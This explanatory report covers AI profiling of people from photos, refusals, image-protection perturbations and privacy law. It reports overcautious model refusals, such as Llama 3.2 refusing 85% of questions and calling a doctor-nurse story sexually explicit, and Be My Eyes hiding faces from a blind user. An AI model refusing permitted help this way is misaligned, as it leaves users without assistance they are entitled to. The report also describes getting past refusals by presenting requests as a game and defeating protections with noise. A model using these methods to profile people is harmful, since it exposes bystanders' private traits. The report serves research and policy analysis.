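To measure this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, built a dataset called PAPI. They asked 251 volunteers in 31 occupations to choose ten photos each and to state 12 facts about themselves, including age, sex, income, health and personality type. The researchers also built HolmesEye, a system that profiles a person from such a set in five steps:

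1. A VLM describes each photo separately.
2. It examines the photos in groups of three, looking for links such as an object that appears twice.
3. A language model combines these notes into a draft profile and lists the facts it can't yet determine.
4. The VLM goes back to the photos to answer the open questions.
5. The language model writes the final profile.

The table compares HolmesEye with a single, carefully worded prompt. Both used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the scores run from 0 to 100.

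| Trait | Single prompt | HolmesEye |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Age | 85.6 | 96.1 |
| Region | 86.3 | 96.3 |
| Occupation | 81.0 | 94.3 |
| Income | 79.1 | 93.6 |
| Personality type | 59.2 | 70.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 79.7 | 90.5 |

HolmesEye was barely better than the single prompt at inferring sex, which is usually obvious from one photo, but it was much better at inferring income and occupation. Fifty people who tried the same task averaged 75.5 and took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took under three and a half.

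The scores probably overstate the system's accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself graded the answers on age, region, occupation and personality, giving partial credit for near misses, so a 96 for age doesn't mean that 96% of the ages were right. The volunteers had also picked photos that hinted at the facts in question, and the photos in an ordinary album might not.

More photos helped. With the single prompt, Claude scored 62.2 on five photos, 72.5 on seven and 79.7 on ten. The size of this effect is uncertain. Liu and colleagues say they ran this test on 50 volunteers, but all four models' scores for ten photos are identical to their scores for all 251 volunteers, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

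People may underestimate how much their pictures reveal about their income. *Through Their Eyes* (2025) asked 17 people what vision-language models could infer from videos on social media. Fourteen mentioned location and 13 age or gender, but only seven mentioned income.

### Combining pictures with posts

A real profiler would also have the text that people post with their pictures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, tested six models on posts with and without images. They considered it unethical to infer private facts about real users without their consent, so they used AI to invent more than 500 users, write their posts and generate the pictures. Two language models then scored each inference from 0 to 100. The table shows the average scores across the six models.

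| Trait | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.5 | 92.9 |
| Age | 7.2 | 44.0 |
| Appearance | 4.4 | 28.5 |
| Occupation | 59.2 | 72.2 |
| Location | 49.8 | 48.0 |
| Hobbies | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| Income | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Images made the most difference for sex, age and appearance. They added nothing for location and hobbies, which people often mention in their posts.

The jump from 18.5 to 92.9 for sex is less dramatic than it looks. Random guessing would score about 50, so the models must often have given no usable answer when they had only text, and the pictures gave them enough evidence to answer. An image generator made those pictures, so they probably show people who look conventionally male or female, which makes the task easier than it would be with real users.

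Li and colleagues also compared four of the models with 20 graduate students, and report an average score of 37 for the students and 47 to 54 for the models. But the models' scores for the individual traits average only 39 to 49. By that measure, Gemini led the students by about 12 points and the other three models led by only two to five. The models took between one and three and a quarter hours to do the task, compared with eight hours for the students.

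### From rough traits to one person

Age and gender aren't secret, and neither identifies anyone alone, but each narrows the set of people a profile could describe. Suppose someone wants to find the person behind an anonymous account in a country of 50 million people. The pictures suggest that she is a woman in her thirties who lives in a town of 40,000 and works as a nurse.

| What the pictures show | People who fit |
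|---|---|
| Lives in the country | 50,000,000 |
| Lives in the town | 40,000 |
| Is in her thirties | 5,000 |
| Is a woman | 2,500 |
| Is a nurse | 45 |

The count assumes that one resident in eight is in their thirties, that half of those are women, that 1% are nurses, and that nine in ten nurses are women. Forty-five people are few enough to check by hand, and one more detail, such as an unusual breed of dog, might narrow them to one person.

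The town narrowed the search most, dividing the number of candidates by 1,250, while age divided it by eight and gender by two. Gender narrows the search more when it is uncommon in the group. If the account holder were a man, the same facts would leave only five nurses.

Errors make the search less certain. A 10-year age band often misses the person's real age, and widening it to 20 years roughly doubles the number of candidates. A wrong guess about gender is worse, because it removes the right person from the list and may lead the searcher to accuse or harass someone else.

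Precise facts narrow the list much faster. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, cite the finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States. A rough calculation shows why. There are about 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and gender. In a postcode area with 8,000 residents, spread evenly over those combinations, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is

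(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 87%

A photo of a birthday cake with the person's age on it, posted on their birthday, reveals their date of birth, which their face alone does not.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues sort the contents of pictures into four levels of risk. Faces and passport numbers are at the top because either can identify a person on its own. Age, gender and location cues are at the third level because they become risky only in combination. They found that leading vision-language models recognised obvious risks well but consistently underestimated the risk from combinations. An assistant that warns people before they post a picture might therefore miss this risk.

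### People who never posted anything

A photo often includes people other than the person who posted it. If a user asks a model to "Describe everyone in this picture in detail", it can give an apparent age and gender for each of them, including strangers in the background.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues put people in the background at the lowest level of risk. That is reasonable for a blurred passer-by in a busy street, but the location can make the risk much higher. If a tourist's photo shows a woman in her thirties walking into an addiction clinic, and the post gives the town and date, one of her colleagues who finds the picture may recognise her. Her presence there is more sensitive than anything the tourist has revealed about themselves.

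Someone who appears in a friend's picture probably doesn't know that it exists, so she can't ask anyone to delete it. Even a person with no social media account could be profiled in detail if ten friends each posted one picture of them. In all three profiling tests, the goal was to infer facts about the owner of the pictures, so the results don't show how well profiling would work on other people who appear in them.

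### When models refuse

Companies train many models to decline questions about the people in a picture. These refusals could in principle stop a profiler at the first step, but they are very inconsistent.

In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked several models for the age and ethnicity of people in 435 selfies and identity photos. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini often refused. Yet Sajib and colleagues got age estimates from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Liu and colleagues got them from Gemini 2.0 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

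How often a model refuses depends partly on how the request is worded. When Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V plainly for a private fact, it refused 54.5% of the time. When they presented the task as a game, it refused 1.2% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 76.0%. Researchers who measure accuracy look for wording that gets answers, so their studies make models look more willing to answer than an ordinary user would find them. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-4V refused less often than any other model.

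Datta and colleagues sent each request to alter a photo five times, and a GPT model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. Sending each request only once would not reveal this inconsistency.

*VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models refused to answer questions about pictures of people. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time when the person was Asian and 35% when the person was Black. The rates for Phi-3.5-Vision were 65% and 54%. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Refusals may protect people's privacy, but they also make an assistant less useful to people who want help with pictures of their own family.

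The models in these tests are of different ages, and companies change what they train models to refuse. According to OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, which describes its safety work on the model, the company had added refusals for most requests about sensitive traits. Its 2024 card for GPT-4o listed gender identity among the things the model should refuse to infer from a voice, but allowed cautious answers about a speaker's accent. That would explain why, in the pay experiment, GPT-4o declined to say whether a speaker was male or female.

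Models also tend to refuse requests for less identifying facts, such as age, while answering those about location. Xu and colleagues tested models on street views containing text such as signs. GPT-4o, which often wouldn't estimate an age, named the right country for 98% of the views, the city for 60% and the exact postcode for 27%. Only GPT-4V refused, for less than 2% of the views. In the worked count, the town narrowed the search far more than age and gender together.

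Anyone who wants to avoid refusals can download a model that rarely refuses. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) asked three open models direct questions about people's age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. LLaVA 1.5 refused 2.8% of the questions and Qwen2.5-VL 9.0%, but InternVL3 refused 53.7%. Refusals can discourage casual curiosity about a stranger, but they are a weak defence against someone building profiles in bulk.

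### Features that companies withdrew

Companies have also removed the function itself. In February 2020 Google stopped its Cloud Vision service from labelling people in pictures as "man" or "woman". It told developers that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance and that the labels could reinforce unfair bias. The service now uses neutral labels such as "person".

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its Face service that estimated age, gender, emotion and several other attributes, such as hair and make-up. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had a year to stop using them. Microsoft made an exception for accessibility and kept using the features in Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

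Withdrawing a feature is more reliable than refusing requests for it, because rewording a request can't produce an output that the software doesn't have. But a withdrawal covers only one product. Five years after Google removed gender labels from Cloud Vision, its general model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a gender for every picture in Elobaid's test.

### Altering a picture before posting it

People can try to protect their own pictures by blurring or pixelating faces, but this leaves the body, clothes and surroundings visible. In Xing and colleagues' test, blurring reduced the number of words about age, gender and similar traits in LLaVA 1.5's descriptions by only 1.5%. Covering the people completely reduced it by 99% but also removed most of what the pictures showed.

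A newer approach makes changes that are hard for people to see but strongly affect a VLM. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, describe ImageProtector, which changes each colour value in a picture by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program searches for the set of changes, δ, that gives the highest average value of

P(refusal | picture + δ, question)

over many possible questions. P is the probability that the chosen model will answer with a refusal.

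The researchers tried this on six open models. When the program was given the profiler's question in advance, the models refused 95% of questions about the protected pictures. When it had only general sample questions, they refused 86%. Protecting one picture against one model took 10 to 46 minutes on a graphics processor. At that rate, an album of 500 would take about 3.5 to 16 days.

A profiler could also undo much of the protection by adding a little random noise to the picture. This cut LLaVA 1.5's refusals from over 90% to nearly zero, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on unprotected pictures from 92% to about 80%. Shao and colleagues cite that loss as a reason noise isn't a good countermeasure, but someone profiling thousands of people would probably accept the lower accuracy.

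Xing and colleagues' own method, PrivMark, is more selective. It aims to make a model omit traits such as age and gender but still answer other questions about the picture. The researchers compared it with ImageProtector and with random noise of the same strength. They prepared the pictures using only Qwen2.5-VL, then tested them on other companies' models. The table gives the reduction in words that reveal such traits.

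| Model | Random noise | ImageProtector | PrivMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 34% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 30% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1% | 4% | 6% |

Both methods worked far better on the model they were prepared for than on the commercial ones, and they had almost no effect on Gemini. ImageProtector's 97% also came with a large drop in Qwen's accuracy on unrelated questions about protected pictures, from 63% to 27%. With PrivMark, it fell to 50%.

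PrivMark works best when a picture is altered for one purpose, either to keep traits out of descriptions or to make the model refuse direct questions. When one alteration had to do both, LLaVA 1.5 refused 53% of the direct questions instead of 73%, and the reduction in revealing words fell from 60% to 48%. Xing and colleagues warn that a profiler who knows about the method may be able to counteract it, and that it should not be called a privacy guarantee.

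These methods can't protect pictures that are already online, or people in pictures that somebody else posts. ImageProtector also makes models refuse harmless questions, so a blind person couldn't get a description of a picture that a friend had protected.

### The case against refusing every time

Sighted people can see roughly how old someone is and how they present themselves, and blind people who use an AI model to describe pictures often want the same information. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who was testing the app Be My Eyes, told The New York Times in 2023 that it had stopped describing faces and gave a message that they had been obscured for privacy reasons. He felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. Describing a friend's photo to one user also does much less harm than adding thousands of strangers to a database, although the model receives much the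 same request in both cases.

Child protection depends on age estimates too. A platform that uses a model to check pictures for sexual abuse has to judge whether the person shown appears to be a child, and Meta's scans for users under 13 rely on the same ability. A company could use a specialised estimator for this and still have its public chatbot refuse to estimate ages, but that wouldn't work if the chatbot itself has to recognise that the user on camera is nine years old.

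Refusals can also hide bias. Xu and colleagues tested whether models treated people differently by gender, race or age. Meta's Llama 3.2 came out as the fairest, but it had refused 85% of the questions. In one case it declined to write a story about a doctor and a nurse, saying this would be sexually explicit. *Silenced Biases* (2025) argues that refusals by text models also often give "a false appearance of fairness".

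Auditors can avoid refusals by not asking about the person pictured. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes giving a model a photo of the supposed user with an unrelated request, such as to write a story or explain a term. No model refused, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the auditors could check whether the answers varied with the person in the photo. They still needed to know the gender of the people pictured, and in large audits that label often comes from a model.

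Social scientists who use models to label people have a related problem, because anyone the model declines to label drops out of the data. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examined this in models that infer gender or race from names. Some rewordings of the prompt reduced refusals, but all of them also made the remaining labels less accurate.

One compromise is to let models describe what is visible but have them refuse to guess the rest. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) tests this on software that finds whatever a user names in a picture. The researchers trained it to accept phrases such as "the man" and "the child" but refuse ones about religion, nationality or sexual orientation. On 4,317 real photos, it refused the identity words from its training 99.7% of the time and wrongly refused acceptable phrases only 1.2% of the time. But it refused identity words that were not in its training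 just 12.5% of the time, accepting "the immigrant" and "the Arab", for example. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to refuse some sensitive traits will refuse others.

Companies could also limit how many people a user can ask about. Shao and colleagues point out that commercial services usually restrict the number of requests and are more likely to notice suspicious bulk use. A limit would let a blind user ask about a family photo while making it harder to profile a whole town, but it wouldn't affect someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

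## Consent and the law

Privacy law sometimes gives people a right to prevent a system from estimating their age or gender, usually by requiring their consent. A model's refusal or an altered picture can make the estimate harder, but neither gives them that right. Under the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it. For an estimate made from a face, that means telling people beforehand, offering a real alternative to those who decline, and giving them a way to object.

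Companies often don't need consent, however. The GDPR also lets them use personal data to meet a legal obligation, or to pursue a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. People have a right to object to the second kind of use but not the first. The UK has kept almost the same rules. *Expectations for age assurance and data protection compliance*, from the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, names these two as the most likely legal grounds for an age check. A law that requires age checks can therefore remove both the need for consent and the right to object.

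### Three pictures, three kinds of consent

A selfie taken for an age check comes closest to real consent, because the person takes the photo and knows why. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) that a service must also tell people which data it will use, who else will receive it, how long it will be kept and how to challenge a wrong result. The EDPB adds that the service should offer another method to people who can't or don't want to use the first one. If the only other method is to upload a passport, someone without a passport has no real choice.

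Where a website relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's consent for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. The operator can't tell whether a child's own consent is valid until it knows the child's age, which the selfie is meant to establish.

Consent is much weaker when a company scans a photo long after someone posted it. Someone who put a birthday picture on Instagram in 2019 could not have known that Meta would start scanning pictures for signs of childhood in 2026. Because Meta hasn't named the countries where the scans run, many users can't tell whether they're affected. They can avoid the scans only by deleting their pictures or leaving the platform. Proving their age to Meta corrects a wrong result but doesn't stop the scanning. Other people in the pictures get no notice.

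A stranger filmed by a shop camera has none of the three protections. She probably doesn't know the software exists, her only alternative is to shop elsewhere, and she can't object to an estimate nobody has told her about.

### The cameras in Cadillac Fairview's malls

The best-documented case of this kind is in Canada, where Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest mall owners, installed touch-screen maps with small cameras behind the glass. From 31 May to 31 July 2018, software in 12 malls used the cameras to estimate the age and gender of people nearby. This became public when a visitor to a Calgary mall posted a photo to Reddit showing program names such as "FaceEncoder" on a screen. The privacy commissioners for Canada, Alberta and British Columbia then investigated, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation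 Limited* (2020) sets out their findings.

The software detected each face, held a picture of it for a few milliseconds, and converted the picture into a list of numbers with FaceNet, a program designed for face recognition. It then calculated the probability that the person was in each of eight age groups, and that they were male or female. It gave one visitor a 54% probability of being 38 to 43 and a 33% probability of being 48 to 53. The groups had gaps between them, so a 35-year-old didn't fit into any.

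Cadillac Fairview told the commissioners that it kept only anonymous estimates. When the commissioners obtained the database from Mappedin, the company that ran the software, they found 5,061,324 of FaceNet's numerical descriptions of faces, each stored with a time and place. Mappedin could not explain why it had kept the descriptions, because the programmer responsible had left. The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had used them to identify people, but ruled that they were sensitive biometric information because they could have been used that way.

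Cadillac Fairview argued that its privacy policy covered any consent it needed. The policy was 5,000 words long, and the passage about cameras that might help in "predicting demographic information" came about 2,300 words in. Stickers on the mall doors mentioned only safety and security. When an investigator asked for the policy at a guest services desk, the employee seemed confused.

The commissioners concluded that Cadillac Fairview should have used the screen to ask people for permission before taking their picture, and let them use the map even if they said no. The company disagreed with the findings. It had already switched off the software, and it deleted the data, but it refused to promise that it would ask for opt-in consent if it ever used the software again.

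The commissioners accepted that an estimate such as "male, 38 to 43" isn't personal information by itself. It became personal because the company stored it with the description of the face, the place and the time. They also ruled that holding a picture for a few milliseconds counts as collecting personal information, so an operator in Canada whose camera stores nothing would probably still need some form of consent.

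### When a face becomes biometric data

Article 4 of the EU's GDPR defines biometric data as data about someone's body or behaviour, produced by technical processing, that "allow or confirm" their unique identification. An ordinary photograph isn't biometric data until someone processes it in a way that allows identification. Article 9 applies stricter rules to biometric data used "for the purpose of" unique identification. It includes them in its "special categories", along with data about health and religion, and generally requires explicit consent or a specific exception, such as an important public interest. Age and gender are not special categories.

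Since 2020, companies have relied on an EDPB example of a shop that tailors adverts to customers' age and gender. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the shop stays outside Article 9 provided that its system only classifies people and creates no template for recognising them. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site, Article 9 does apply if the shop stores templates so that it can recognise returning visitors and continue their adverts, even if it never learns their names.

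Spain's privacy regulator applied this reasoning to an age-check company and fined it €950,000, according to datenschutz notizen's *Key GDPR lessons from an AEPD decision*. The company argued that its software only estimated ages, but its app also stored a template of each user's face and later used it to check that the same person was using the account. The regulator looked at the whole service and concluded that Article 9 applied. It also objected that the company had turned on research use of people's data by default, since consent requires some action from them.

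The harder case is an estimator that stores nothing. It still computes an encoding of each face, and if that encoding could identify someone, it might be biometric data for the fraction of a second that it exists. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested whether the encodings from 14 networks, most of them estimators of age, gender or other facial traits, could be used to judge whether two photographs showed the same person.

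To compare the networks, he set each one so that it wrongly matched 1% of the pairs showing different people. On a standard collection of press photographs, a face recognition network then missed 0.23% of the pairs showing the same person, while the age estimators missed between 27% and 95%. When the two pictures were taken up to 30 years apart, the age estimators missed at least 96%. US standards for identity checks allow only one false match in 10,000. At that setting, the age estimators missed 64% to 99% of the same-person pairs even on the press photographs.

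Marshalkin concludes that age estimators can't identify anyone and describes their performance as at or near chance, which is true of the weakest ones but not the best. At a false match rate of 1%, a network that guessed at random would miss 99% of the true pairs, while the best age estimator, which Marshalkin's own employer sells, missed 27%. In a search for one person among 10,000, it would return about 100 wrong faces and, nearly three times in four, the right one. That would narrow the search considerably, though it wouldn't identify the person.

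When Marshalkin trained a small add-on to recognise people from the same network's encodings, the share it missed fell from 27% to 2%. He argues that the add-on makes it a different system, and that photographs also contain a person's identity without counting as biometric data. This argument is reasonable for encodings that are discarded immediately, but weaker for those a company stores, because someone could train the add-on later.

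He also accepts that an estimator built on a frozen face recognition network could still identify people, but says no such model is in use. SwinAge, the estimator that engineers built for India's identity programme, has this design. The legal answer may therefore differ between estimators, even if they give only an age.

A regulator can also reject a camera without deciding whether it processes biometric data. In July 2025 the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, rejected cameras that estimated the age of customers in tobacco shops. The cameras showed the shopkeeper a green or red light, processed everything on the device and stored no pictures. The CNIL still called them "neither necessary nor proportionate", because shopkeepers already have to check the identity documents of customers who may be minors, and the cameras scanned everyone who came in. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance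 or safeguard* (2025) adds that customers could not object, because they had to be scanned to buy anything.

The trade press disagreed with the CNIL. Biometric Update's *Age estimation at the shop, age verification online* calls the fear of normalizing surveillance "a laughable concern" when nearly everyone carries a camera. Génération Sans Tabac's *"Augmented" cameras in tobacco shops* (2025) contains a better argument for the cameras, although its publisher supports the CNIL. It cites test purchases in which two thirds of French tobacconists sold to minors, so the existing checks are clearly failing. But shopkeepers who ignore the law could also ignore the camera's red light.

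Inferring gender is harder to justify than inferring age, because few services need to know a person's gender. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the French railway, that a company did not need customers' titles ("Monsieur" or "Madame") to sell them tickets, even if it wanted to address them personally. A shop would find it at least as hard to show that it needs to guess gender from faces. In March 2025 the court ruled that people can have an official record corrected if it misstates their gender identity. But people can't easily use that right if they don't know that a camera has classified them.

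### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, regulates systems that sort people by their biometric data. Three of its provisions matter here:

| Provision | What it does | Age and gender | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophical convictions, sex life or sexual orientation | Not on the list | February 2025 |
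| Annex III | Classes as high-risk any system that sorts people by "sensitive or protected attributes" | Disputed | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50 | Requires whoever uses a biometric categorisation system to tell the people exposed to it | Covered if the system uses biometric data | 2 August 2026 |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans using biometrics to sort people by certain traits, but gender is not among those listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which reproduces the article's list. When the Act was still a draft, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for a broader ban that included gender, according to ITPro's *EU privacy watchdogs call for facial recognition ban in public spaces*.

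It is unclear whether age and gender estimators are high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination by sex and age, so both are protected attributes in the ordinary sense. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that courts use to interpret it, refers to the characteristics in Article 9 of the GDPR, which include neither. If estimators are high-risk, their developers will have to manage risks, test accuracy, check the training data for bias and allow for human oversight. This would require them to measure the differences between groups that NIST found.

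The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers biometrics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged, so the duty to tell people when biometric systems are categorising them appears to apply already.

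All three provisions depend on what counts as biometric data. The Act's definition leaves out the GDPR's requirement that the data allow identification, so it would cover almost any estimate from a face or voice. Under another recital, however, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. A company could therefore argue that its estimator uses no biometric data and that it has no duty to tell anyone.

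The Act also defines a categorisation system by its purpose. A general chatbot that answers "How old does she look?" probably doesn't qualify, but a product that uses the same model to sort a shop's customers by age probably does.

### The United Kingdom

UK law pushes websites towards estimating age. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, sites with pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders need "highly effective" age checks. According to POST, the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In January 2025 Ofcom listed facial age estimation as an acceptable method, along with identity documents, bank and credit card checks, mobile operators' records and email-based estimation. It ruled out asking people to state their own age (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*).

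The ICO considers that facial age estimation generally doesn't use special-category data, because its purpose isn't to identify anyone. It reached that view in 2022 after working with Yoti, but didn't decide whether the estimates involve biometric data. Its 2024 guidance suggests that data may be biometric if they make identification possible, whatever the company intends. Yoti says its model is "physically unable" to identify a person. Marshalkin didn't name Yoti, but his results for a rival's product show why a company should publish a test of such a claim instead of just asserting it.

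Under ordinary privacy law, a company still has to show that the check is necessary, collect as little data as possible and assess the risks in advance. POST adds that equality law may apply if the software works less well for some groups, and that courts haven't tested how human rights law applies to age estimation. A court may do so if officers begin to use the estimates on asylum seekers in 2027.

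### Illinois and other US states

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is probably the strictest US law on face scans. It requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. At $1,000 each, scanning 100,000 people without consent could cost a company $100 million.

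The Illinois law doesn't mention age estimation, and no court seems to have ruled on whether it covers software that only estimates age. Marshalkin writes that courts have consistently applied the law to face geometry taken from photographs, whatever the purpose. His example is Sosa v. Onfido (2022), in which a judge refused to dismiss a claim against a company that compares selfies with identity documents. But that company was verifying identity, not just estimating age. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the law doesn't cover numerical descriptions of faces that can't identify anyone. Whether the law covers an age estimator would then depend, as in Europe, on what its encodings can reveal.

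Other states require age checks. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify that visitors are adults. The law forbids the sites to keep identifying information afterwards. A company operating nationwide may therefore have to check ages in one state and risk being sued in another over how it checks them.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Under the law, an amendment to the Online Safety Act, a platform can't make a government identity document the only way to prove age. It must destroy the information it collects for the check after using it, and it needs a person's specific and voluntary consent to use that information for anything else.

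The ban on requiring documents makes estimation more attractive, but an age limit of 16 is hard to enforce with it. Yoti reports a mean absolute error of 1.3 years for teenagers. If those errors were unbiased and followed a bell curve, about 27% of 15-year-olds would be estimated to be 16 or older. According to Rijo, Ofcom also acknowledges that far fewer tools can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can tell children from adults.

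Australia's online safety regulator has told platforms that checking every user's age may be unreasonable if they can already infer ages from data they hold. Most adults then don't have to take a selfie, but the platform analyses every user's posts, friends and habits, and most users will never notice.

### Protecting children and collecting less

Child-safety laws require services to find the minors among their users, which means assessing the adults too. If 5% of a site's users are under 18, it has to assess 19 adults for every minor. Privacy law requires services to collect no more data than they need.

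The best argument for checking users' ages is that simply asking for a date of birth doesn't work, because a child can type in any date. Pornography and contact with predatory adults can do children lasting harm. A face estimate also requires less from adults than a passport check, since it doesn't reveal their name or address, and people without documents can use it. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents the companies that sell the checks, argues on its website that protecting children is a public interest strong enough to make consent unnecessary, even for sensitive data.

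The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement for privacy-preserving age assurance* (2026) warns that indiscriminate age checks could seriously threaten people's rights, and mentions parental controls and digital education as other ways to protect children. Adults may avoid legal material if they have to show their face to see it. The EDPB says security breaches "should be expected" because so many companies now run checks. Advertisers or the police could also later use a system built to protect children.

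The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The EDPB accepts age checks where the risk to children justifies them, but considers that checking every user of a service that is harmless for all ages would fail the necessity test. A check limited to pornography or to private messages from strangers is therefore much easier to defend than one that everyone must pass to use a platform at all.

### What the proposed compromises solve

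**Estimating on the device.** The user's phone can run the estimator and send the website only "over 18" or "under 18". Specialised estimators are small enough for this, and the identity company Incode released such a product in July 2026, according to *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device* (McConvey, 2026). The picture stays on the phone, so criminals can't steal it from a server. But the website has to trust a device that the user controls, and a teenager might install a modified app that always reports "over 18". Local processing also doesn't make a check voluntary, as the French tobacco shops showed.

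An estimator needs the picture only for an instant, so a company can delete it immediately and leave no picture to leak, but outsiders can't see whether it has done so. Cadillac Fairview assured investigators that it kept only anonymous estimates, but its contractor held five million face descriptions. Deletion also removes the evidence people would need to appeal against a wrong estimate and auditors would need to measure errors. A company could keep the estimate without the picture, and measure the estimator's accuracy on a separate group of paid volunteers. An independent inspection of its servers would make its promise to delete pictures more credible.

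A website can rely on a third party for proof of age. A separate company checks a person's age once and puts a digitally signed token on their phone showing only that they are over 18. When the person visits the website, it checks the signature and lets them in. The website never sees a face or a name, and the company need not learn which sites the person visits.

A token that someone uses repeatedly could still be used to track them, because two websites could compare tokens and discover that they have the same visitor. The EDPB describes two solutions. The issuer can supply a batch of single-use tokens, or the phone can use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the website that the person holds a valid proof of age without revealing anything else. The European Commission has developed an app for proving age in this way, and the CNIL suggested it as an alternative to the tobacco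 shop cameras.

The token design is the strongest of the three, and a service can combine it with the other two. The issuer must be trustworthy because it still sees a document or a face once. If it estimates age from a face, the token is as prone to error as any other estimate, and a wrong token would work on every site that accepts it. An adult could also lend a phone to a child. People without a smartphone or documents would need another way to prove their age.

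All three designs were made for someone who knows that a check is taking place. They don't protect a person whose photo a platform already holds, or a shopper who walks past a camera and has no chance to present a token. Their protection depends on rules about whether anyone may scan their images.
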